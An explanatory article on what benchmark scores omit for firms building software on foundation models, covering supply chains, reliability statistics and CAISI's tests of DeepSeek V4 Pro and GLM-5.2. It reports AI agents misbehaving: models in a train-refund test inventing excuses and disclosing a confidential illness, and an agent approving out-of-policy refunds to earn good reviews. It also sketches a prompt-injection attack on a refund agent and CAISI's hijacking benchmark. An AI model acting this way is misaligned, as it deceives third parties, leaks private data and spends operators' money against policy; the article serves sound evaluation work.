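# Safety transparency for software built on AI models, and what benchmark scores leave out

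## Building software on someone else's model: what a benchmark score says and leaves out

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and others can build into many different products. Training one takes so much money and computing power that few companies do it, but many write software that uses these models. The company that trains and releases the model is the model developer, known in European Union law as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A company or person who builds software on someone else's model is a downstream developer.

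Developers who build software on AI models often compare the models by their scores on published tests. They can learn from a score how often a model solved a set of test tasks, but not how it behaves under attack, where it came from, how its developer tested it for safety, or when it will change. Model developers usually publish less about these other matters. Safety transparency means disclosing them to the public and to the people who build on the model.

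A small company might sell a customer-service agent to online shops. An agent is a model connected to software tools so that it can take actions as well as write text. This one reads shoppers' emails, looks up their orders, decides whether the shop's policy allows a refund and, if so, pays it. The company picks the model at the top of a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score.

Agents of this type are already on sale. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) announced that an agent on the company's customer-service platform could look up an order, process a refund and update the customer's record "without requiring human intervention". PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reported three more additions to the same product line.

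Mistakes by such systems cost their operators money. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after buying a full-fare ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. A shop that runs the refund agent would be in roughly the same position as Air Canada, and would presumably then turn to the company that sold it the agent.

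### The supply chain

Several firms usually stand between the model developer and the shopper. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), an article on the AI value chain, places hosting services such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Hugging Face between the model developer and the downstream developer, and notes that one firm can fill more than one role. It uses "downstream developer" only for firms that modify a model, such as by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own data). More broadly, the term also covers a company that only writes instructions for a model and connects it to tools, as the refund company does. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) divides the chain more finely, into infrastructure firms, model providers, data providers, intermediaries, consumer-facing firms and users, and finds that some of them know much more than others.

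The refund company writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each email. It also decides which tools the agent can use and with what limits, so it can cap refunds at a fixed sum or send large ones to a person. It can filter incoming mail and outgoing replies, and run its own tests on old emails.

It has no such control over the model itself. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that no single firm fully controls the pipeline and that a downstream developer cannot probe an upstream model as it would one built in-house. If a shop asks why the agent turned down a refund, the company has to base its answer on whatever explanation the firms above it supply, and the paper argues that explanations built this way become less and less dependable. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation in the chain can also add its own system prompt, often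 without the others knowing. If the agent began to treat one group of shoppers worse than another, the company could not tell whether its own prompt, another organisation's or the two together had caused it.

Only the model developer knows the model's provenance, meaning the base model, data and training steps used to make it. Only the developer can check whether test tasks were among the training data, and only it knows which safety tests it ran, what they found, which results it withheld and what changes it plans. A company that builds on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can keep the same version for as long as it likes. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the advantages of open systems because it removes the risk of an unexpected update. The paper also notes that most closed models served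 over the internet come with some built-in protection, such as content filters, while a company running an open model has to find and install its own. Having the weights also does not reveal the training data.

François and colleagues report a growing view that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model inside it. For example, the refund agent can do far less damage if its model drafts refunds for a clerk to approve than if the same model has direct access to the payment system. Even so, they call the safety of the base model crucial. They describe choosing a model as the first step in building an application, and they urge developers to consult safety benchmarks as well as general ones when choosing.

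### Benchmarks, model cards and system cards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. τ-bench, which is close to the refund company's business, tests customer service agents. The agent talks to simulated customers, consults a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings. The usual score is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly. Model developers choose which results to advertise, and benchmarks themselves have faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24.

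The model card was an early attempt to supply information that a benchmark score leaves out. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people at Google, proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. The card would give the model's version and licence, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data behind its test results, and the results broken down by groups of people and by conditions. The paper listed software developers among the intended readers, who could use the card in design decisions. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and found that having one had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

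Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated their format on a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Each does one job, so its intended uses fit in a few lines, which is hardly possible for a model that can draft contracts, write code and answer shoppers' questions. They also accepted that details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

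Some developers now publish a system card alongside their large foundation models. It is longer than a model card and covers the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Safeguards are the refusals trained into a model and the filters around it, both meant to prevent harmful use. The refund company might find a system card for its chosen model, or a model card with little besides benchmark results.

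### What a model can do and what it does

Ordinary benchmarks measure a model's capability, which is what it can do when given a task, rather than its behaviour or reliability. Behaviour is what it does in the situations it meets, including when the task is impossible, the instructions are careless or somebody is trying to deceive it. Reliability is how consistently it does the right thing across repeated attempts and changing conditions, and how bad the results are when it does not.

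Leading models can behave very differently on a task where their success rate is the same, as an experiment by Vals AI, a company that tests models, showed. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes how the company told six AI assistants to recover the price of a cancelled train journey, by any means they could think of, after the deadline for claims had passed. All six asked the passenger's bank to reverse the payment and none succeeded, so a benchmark that scored only that outcome would rate them equal. But Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one Member of Parliament, while Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve simulated weeks. Fable 5.1 found in a confidential email that the passenger's mother was ill, disclosed this to five organisations and wrongly gave it as the reason for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses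 for the passenger's failure to complete the bank's identity checks. Vals AI ran each model only once, in one scenario, so the results cannot separate a model's habits from chance.

The setting where a company deploys its agent can also misdirect it. *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report by Știrile ProTV relaying the American broadcaster CNBC, mentions a customer-service agent that began to approve refunds outside company policy. IBM found that the agent had received good reviews for such refunds and had begun to pursue reviews instead of following the policy. The account is second-hand and gives no figures. Still, approving a refund is well within such an agent's capability, so a capability test would have been unlikely to expose the problem.

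In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page so that an agent that reads them acts for the attacker. The refund agent is an obvious target because it reads mail from strangers and can move money. A shopper might add a line in white text stating that the shop has approved a full refund and that the agent should skip the usual checks. A model can be excellent at working out refunds and still obey that line. Results from agent hijacking tests are direct evidence of this risk, but model developers do not always publish them. Broader reliability tests do not necessarily cover it either. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, measure reliability under natural variation and accidental faults, and leave out deliberate attacks.

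### Averages and rare failures

A benchmark score is an average, so it doesn't show how harmful particular failures are. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

An average score also doesn't show whether the same request gets the same answer each time. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and computed (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in three runs out of five, such as a refund approved three times and refused twice on the same facts, scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Two agents can therefore have the same 60% accuracy but very different consistency. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks every time scores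 1, while an agent that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. The company could learn which requests the first agent gets wrong and route those to a person, but it couldn't do this with the second, which might fail on any request.

Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the study found that overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. On τ-bench, the most capable model from each developer broke the fewest rules, and serious violations were rare, so choosing from the top of a leaderboard is a reasonable way to start. But the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund, the kind that matters most to this company.

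Rabanser and colleagues argue that even capable models need separate tests for reliability. They accept that a model that never errs would be reliable, since it would be consistent by definition. But current models are far from error-free on realistic tasks, and two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways.

The size of the problem grows with the number of steps. To deal with one email the agent may have to find the customer's account, check identity, look up the order, read the policy, work out the sum, call the payment system and write a reply, often with several calls to the model along the way. Suppose there are 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

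0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

and about 18% of emails go wrong somewhere. To get 99% of emails right from start to finish, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, which is one failure in 2,000.

Independence between failures is a strong assumption. The share of emails handled without error could be as high as 99%, if the failures all fall in the same few emails (perhaps those in a language the model handles badly), or as low as 80%, if no two failures fall in the same email. The independent case lies near the pessimistic end of this range, and an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better. But the 99% success rate for a single step may be too high, because tests of single steps start from a clean state, while a real step is affected by earlier errors. Rabanser and colleagues note that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after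 its answers deteriorated in long ones.

The company can test for rare failures, but a clean result proves less than it seems to. Suppose it runs 300 test calls and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean run 5% of the time follows in two lines:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n

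Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a failure rate could be after a run of tests with no failures. After 300 such tests, the rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the agent makes 100,000 calls to the model each day for all the shops that use it, that is up to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, and would still allow ten failures a day.

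Here too the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the test emails resemble real ones. Rewording the same few emails many times adds less information than writing the same number of new ones. Running the 26 usable airline tasks in τ-bench five times each gives 130 runs. If a model had no serious violations in any of them, the limit on its violation rate would be about 2.3% if every run were independent. If the five runs of each task always had the same result, there would in effect be only 26 tests, and the limit would be about 11%. The calculation does not apply to attackers, because they do not send a random sample of mail. They look for a message that works and send it again, so a failure rate measured on ordinary customers puts no limit on how often attackers succeed.

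How much this matters depends on who checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The refund company could have a clerk approve every payment, but would then lose much of the saving it hoped to sell.

### One configuration

A benchmark score measures a model in one configuration: the exact version, settings, filters, tools and surrounding software used in the test. The refund company's configuration will differ from the leaderboard's in nearly all of these. The company has its own prompt, order database and payment tool, and it gets the model through a hosting service that may add filters.

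Rabanser and colleagues tested models on five paraphrases of each task and found that some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Most of the same models coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail. The researchers used one set of surrounding software for each benchmark and warn that another could have produced different results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the software that runs the agent and the judge that marks the answers. A model may rank first because it suits a benchmark's particular tasks, and it may lose that lead when handling a shop's correspondence.

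Failures can also arise in the connection between the model and the company's other software. In August 2026 a Delta passenger reported that she had asked the airline's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. According to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe*, the assistant told her the return was still booked, but the refund record she posted showed that the airline had cancelled both flights. The blogger suspects that the assistant asked to cancel the whole ticket, or that the airline's system interpreted the request that way. The evidence is one customer's complaint, and the cause is a guess. Under either explanation, a benchmark that didn't include Delta's ticketing system could not have detected the fault.

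Older engineering fields define reliability for a particular configuration. Rabanser and colleagues give the classical definition as the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. They do not think this definition can be applied to AI agents yet. An agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, which makes it unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will receive, and the software and data around it keep changing. Their measurements are a working substitute until the definition's terms are settled for agents.

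### What the company would want to know

Before it connects the model to a payment system, the company would want answers to questions such as these:

- Who trained the model, from which base model and on what data?
- Did the benchmark's tasks or answers appear in the training data?
- Which version, settings and tools produced the score, and does the hosting service offer that same version?
- How often does the model obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email?
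- What does it do when it cannot complete a task honestly?
- How often does it pay the wrong sum, and how large are its worst errors?
- Does it reach the same decision when the same request arrives twice, or in other words?
- Which safety tests did the model developer run, and what did it leave out of the published results?
- Has anyone other than the model developer tested the model?
- Which safeguards are in the model itself, and which exist only in the hosted service?
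- Has any other firm in the chain added instructions of its own?
- When will the model change, how much warning will the company get, and can it stay on the old version?
- If the model developer discovers a serious fault after release, whom will it tell?

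## DeepSeek V4 Pro: the developer's benchmark results and an independent test

V4 Pro is an open-weight model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and it can take in a million tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one). Control and price would attract the company that sells the refund agent. It could download the model and keep the same version for years, or pay DeepSeek $1.74 per million tokens read and $3.48 per million written.

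DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro at its highest effort setting with five rival models on 22 benchmarks. One rival was Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier. On the 21 benchmarks with scores for both models, V4 Pro led on eight and trailed on 13, eight of them by less than two points. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, V4 Pro scored 80.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%.

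On 1 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, published its own test of the model. CAISI (2026) interpreted DeepSeek's figures as placing V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but its own results placed V4 near GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The two accounts differ less than this comparison suggests, because DeepSeek acknowledges in its report that V4 trails the leading models by roughly three to six months on reasoning and is slightly worse than the leading closed models on agent tasks.

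### How CAISI tested the model

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports that it committed to this set in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and is scored on how many hidden tests the new version passes. The other is the "semi-private" set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2. A few outside parties may have seen these puzzles.

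CAISI ran V4 on cloud servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. For the software and cyber benchmarks, it used the same agent software for every model and limited each to one million weighted tokens on PortBench and the cyber benchmark, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The match makes it unlikely that CAISI ran a damaged or badly configured copy of V4, but it is a weaker check on the agent tests because GPQA-Diamond needs no tools.

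| Benchmark | Domain | Tasks | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber security | Public | 32% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | Public | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | Held-out | 44% | 60% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | Public | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | Public | 90% | 91% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | Held-out | 46% | 63% |
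| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% |

V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 in science and slightly better in mathematics. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the cyber benchmark, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

Some of the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in a score) for V4: 2.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified and 5.4 on PortBench. It gives none for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6's standard errors are similar to those of the other strong models in that report, the five-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, which is weak evidence that the models differ. The 16-point gap on PortBench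 is about 2.4 times, which is fairly strong evidence.

The mathematics benchmarks are little help in judging which model is stronger, because nearly every model now does well on them. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored between 90% and 93% on all three but only 41% on PortBench. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to an instrument with a limited range, which cannot separate models when its tasks are all too hard or all too easy for them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer give useful information about new models.

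### From nine scores to one ranking

CAISI reduced these results to one number per model with a method based on item response theory. Researchers developed the theory for exams. Starting from a record of which students answered which questions correctly, it estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. In the version it uses, the probability that a model solves a task is

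p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. CAISI looked for the values of θ and δ that best fitted its results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

In this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so that ratio is the same for every task. CAISI reports θ on a scale like that of chess ratings, where 200 points change the odds by a factor of about three. Its GLM-5.2 report gives the scale as a factor of ten per 400 points, which is √10, or about 3.16, per 200 points.

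Opus 4.6 has a rating of 999 and V4 a rating of 800. For a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time:

Odds for Opus 4.6 = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

Odds for V4 ≈ 1 / 3.16 ≈ 0.32

Chance for V4 ≈ 0.32 / (1 + 0.32) ≈ 0.24

V4 would therefore solve it about a quarter of the time. On an easier task that Opus 4.6 solves 99% of the time, V4 would succeed about 97% of the time. It would then fail about three times as often as Opus 4.6, which would matter to a company that has to pay for the errors.

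The odds implied by the scores in the table differ by less than a factor of three. The gap is widest on ARC-AGI-2, where the odds are 1.70 for Opus 4.6 and 0.85 for V4, a factor of two. The differences are this small partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks and never solve another third, and Opus 4.6 solves each of the rest half the time. With a 200-point gap in the ratings, Opus 4.6 would score 50% and V4 about 41%, a difference of only nine points on the benchmark.

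The formula also assumes that a single kind of ability applies to every task, and V4 fits this assumption poorly. It is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and far behind in cyber security, so its overall rating depends on how much each domain counts. CAISI weighted all five domains equally. Abstract reasoning and cyber security have only one benchmark each, out of nine in total, so two benchmarks on which V4 did badly make up two-fifths of the weight. A company that wants a model to answer shoppers' emails has no particular reason to use these weights. CAISI also ran only some of the cyber tasks on V4 and estimated the full score from those.

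The 95% margins are 28 points for V4 and 27 for Opus 4.6, so the 199-point gap between them is well beyond chance. But the margins only cover uncertainty for this set of benchmarks, and a different set could have produced a different gap. The eight-month lag is a less direct measure because it is the time since American models reached V4's rating, so it also depends on how fast those models were improving. The strongest model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, was rated 1260, which is 460 points above V4 and means about 14 times the odds of success on any given task.

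### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can mislead its customers with accurate scores by publishing only the flattering ones. Suppose two models are equally capable and every score has a standard error of three points. The difference between their scores on one benchmark then has a standard error of about 4.2 points, and each model scores higher about half the time. A developer that published only the benchmarks on which its own model scored higher would show an average lead of about 3.4 points.

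DeepSeek did not go that far, since its table shows V4 trailing Opus 4.6 more often than leading it. But the table leaves out ARC-AGI-2 and any cybersecurity benchmark. It could not have included PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Nothing in CAISI's evaluation suggests that DeepSeek ran the missing tests and hid the results, but a customer who saw only DeepSeek's table would not learn where V4 is weakest.

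CAISI also presented its findings selectively. One of its charts compares the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported with those from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". The benchmarks on which V4 kept up appear only in the full table.

Developers seem to report individual scores accurately. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight companies' models with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. For R1, an earlier DeepSeek model, the published score was 71.5% and Epoch's was 71.7%. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were above Epoch's, by at most 2.8 points. The comparison could not distinguish inflation that small from chance, and it covered only one benchmark and one model per company.

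Firms further down the supply chain may pass on scores without the details needed to judge them. NVIDIA repeats DeepSeek's results in its documentation for V4 Pro but lists the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data as "Undisclosed".

### Test tasks in the training data

Train-test overlap is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks by its own skill but has memorised the answers to 15% of them. It will score

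0.15 + 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.745

or 74.5%. The extra 4.5 points are almost as large as the gap between V4 and Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Auditors have found that no company adequately discloses such overlap.

V4's results are what one would expect if overlap had raised its public scores, but they don't show that DeepSeek trained on test tasks, deliberately or by accident. In software engineering, V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public benchmark and by 16 on the held-out one. However, the public benchmark tests fixing reported faults, while the held-out one tests rewriting programs in a new language, and V4 may be worse at rewriting. The 11-point difference between the two gaps could also be chance, since its standard error is perhaps seven or eight points. V4 also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so its large gaps are not limited to held-out tests.

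Held-out benchmarks are the usual remedy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which CAISI belongs, has started a programme to test models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text. However, outsiders cannot inspect held-out tasks for faults. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench, but did not include one in its evaluation of V4.

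### Faulty tasks: the case of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, shows how flawed a benchmark used across the industry can be. Each task is a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass two sets of hidden tests. One set checks that the problem is gone, and the other checks that everything else still works.

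Many of the original tasks were unfair or unclear. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, kept 500, and published them as SWE-bench Verified. Leading developers later quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised others to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

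The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only one way of solving the problem. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the task description. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

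OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not audit. A model that could not guess or remember the hidden requirements would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The leading models at the time were close together just below that level, with a best score of 80.9%.

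CAISI has since measured about 87% for Opus 4.8 and 90% for Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Such scores may mean that models are guessing or remembering what the tests require. CAISI's scoring method may also contribute. Its July report describes the score as the share of test cases passed, so partly correct work may earn some credit.

OpenAI also found direct evidence of memory. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task in some cases. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the task and the fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI did not work out how many points memory had added to any model's score, and it did not include a DeepSeek model in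 this test.

Tests that reject correct work lower a score, while memorised answers raise it. These effects can change the ranking because models differ in what they have memorised and in how well they guess unstated requirements, so a lead of a point or two on this benchmark means very little. OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores it called unreliable, although its evidence counted against its own models as well. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

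In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had suggested as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter marked 286 as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all the public tasks), and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the true figure could be higher.

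Some of the faults in Pro make tasks too easy, because the tests check only part of the work and let incomplete solutions pass. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken and 72.6% are sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. In DeepSeek's table, V4 scores 55.4% on Pro and Opus 4.6 scores 57.3%, a difference that could easily disappear if the broken tasks were removed.

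### Passing the tests and being fit for use

Code can pass every test and still be unfit for use. METR, an organisation that studies the abilities of AI models, examined this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four programmers who maintain three of the projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models. They decided whether they would merge each change, meaning accept it into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

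Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% would become an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 points below their benchmark scores. Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the original problem.

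METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each model had one attempt and could not revise it after comments, whereas a human programmer normally would. METR thinks that better instructions would remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than V4 and Opus 4.6. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The study does not provide a figure for how much to lower V4's score.

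### Objections to CAISI's result

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the United States competes with China in AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced an earlier test of DeepSeek's models, warned of possible risks to US national security. CAISI might therefore favour tests on which Chinese models do badly.

Several features of the V4 evaluation count against this suspicion. Most of its benchmarks are public, and CAISI published the results on which V4 beat Opus 4.6. CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared their costs, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. DeepSeek itself accepts that V4 is some months behind. But only CAISI can confirm that it fixed its suite in advance, and nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench. The ARC-AGI-2 result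 is somewhat easier to trust because an independent foundation wrote the puzzles.

A second objection is that CAISI and DeepSeek tested the model differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the agent software can move a SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. DeepSeek used its own agent software and allowed up to 500 steps and a context window of 512,000 tokens. CAISI limited the total number of tokens a model could use, which is probably a tighter restriction. It acknowledges that such differences tend to make its SWE-bench Verified scores lower than other testers'. Testers also use different numbers of the benchmark's 500 tasks: OpenAI once ran 477, Epoch runs 484 and CAISI describes a set of 489.

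These differences probably explain part of V4's drop from 80.6% in DeepSeek's report to 74% in CAISI's. Opus 4.6 fell by less than two points, possibly because CAISI's set-up suited it better. Using the same software for every model makes a comparison fairer in one sense, but it can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to work with other tools. Mixing scores from different testers is worse, because the software often varies between models as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks, notes that scores from outside sources generally do not use the same agent software for every model. Agent software is less likely to explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2, since CAISI lists no agent budget for it.

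The refund company would have the same problem with its own hosting service. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found that a model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or shortened answers. When Epoch reached Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, Bedrock did not receive the setting that controls one model's effort. MiniMax, another model developer, reported that its own model's τ-bench score differed by 23 percentage points between two interfaces.

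The result may also be out of date for anyone choosing a model now. DeepSeek's report describes a preview of V4, and CAISI presumably tested that preview in April. Surge AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches 59.7 on the Tuesday Work Index* reports scores of 49.1 for the preview and 59.7 for the later release on Surge's own index of office work. Surge is a commercial vendor, and its index is no more neutral than the others, but a rise of more than ten points suggests that the two versions differ substantially.

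### What the scores are good for

Benchmark scores are still useful, and METR states that its findings are not an argument against using them to compare models. They are most useful for ruling models out. A high score is only a reason to look further, because selection, memorised answers and weak tests can all make a poor model look good. If a model scores very low on a sound benchmark close to the intended work, the buyer has good reason to drop it after checking that strict tests or a poor set-up did not cause the result. CAISI's evidence gives a firm that needs programs rewritten in another language grounds to prefer Opus 4.6 to V4.

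The refund company has much weaker grounds, because none of CAISI's nine benchmarks resembles customer service. The nearest in DeepSeek's table are MCPAtlas and Toolathlon, which test how well a model uses a wide range of software tools. V4 scored 73.6% on MCPAtlas and 51.8% on Toolathlon, compared with 73.8% and 47.2% for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek reported these figures itself, and CAISI did not run either test. If the figures hold up, the eight-month lag may make little difference to this buyer. The company would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred of its own old emails.

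V4's case shows that a developer can report accurate figures that still make a model look more capable than it is, and that an independent test on unseen tasks can correct that impression. It does not show whether V4 is safe to build on, because none of the nine benchmarks measures whether the model refuses harmful requests or resists hidden instructions. The cyber benchmark measures skill at breaking into systems, so a higher score there could mean a more dangerous model. Guidance on automated benchmarks from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes tests of safeguards, and CAISI tests safeguards and agent hijacking separately from capability. The contents list of DeepSeek's report has no section on safety tests.

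## GLM-5.2: strong benchmark results and no published safety results

Z.ai is a Beijing company that researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019 as Zhipu AI. On 16 June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Z.ai rated it higher, placing its coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI's held-out programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

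Z.ai reported benchmark results for coding, which CAISI could check against its own, but none for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards. A company choosing a model for its refund agent in June couldn't tell from Z.ai's results how often GLM-5.2 would obey an instruction hidden in a shopper's email. CAISI's July 2026 report supplied some of the missing measurements.

### How CAISI measures agent hijacking

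In each scenario of a hijacking test, an agent gets an ordinary job, such as summarising the day's mail, and comes across an attacker's hidden instruction while doing it. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, so lower is better.

CAISI's private benchmark, HijackEval, puts the model in a simulated office with emails, calendars and documents. For GLM-5.2, CAISI combined 31 attacks from public sources with four attacker tasks and three routes of entry (an email, a calendar event or a document). For each model, task and route, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and then measured that attack on a separate set, because a real attacker would also test attacks before using one.

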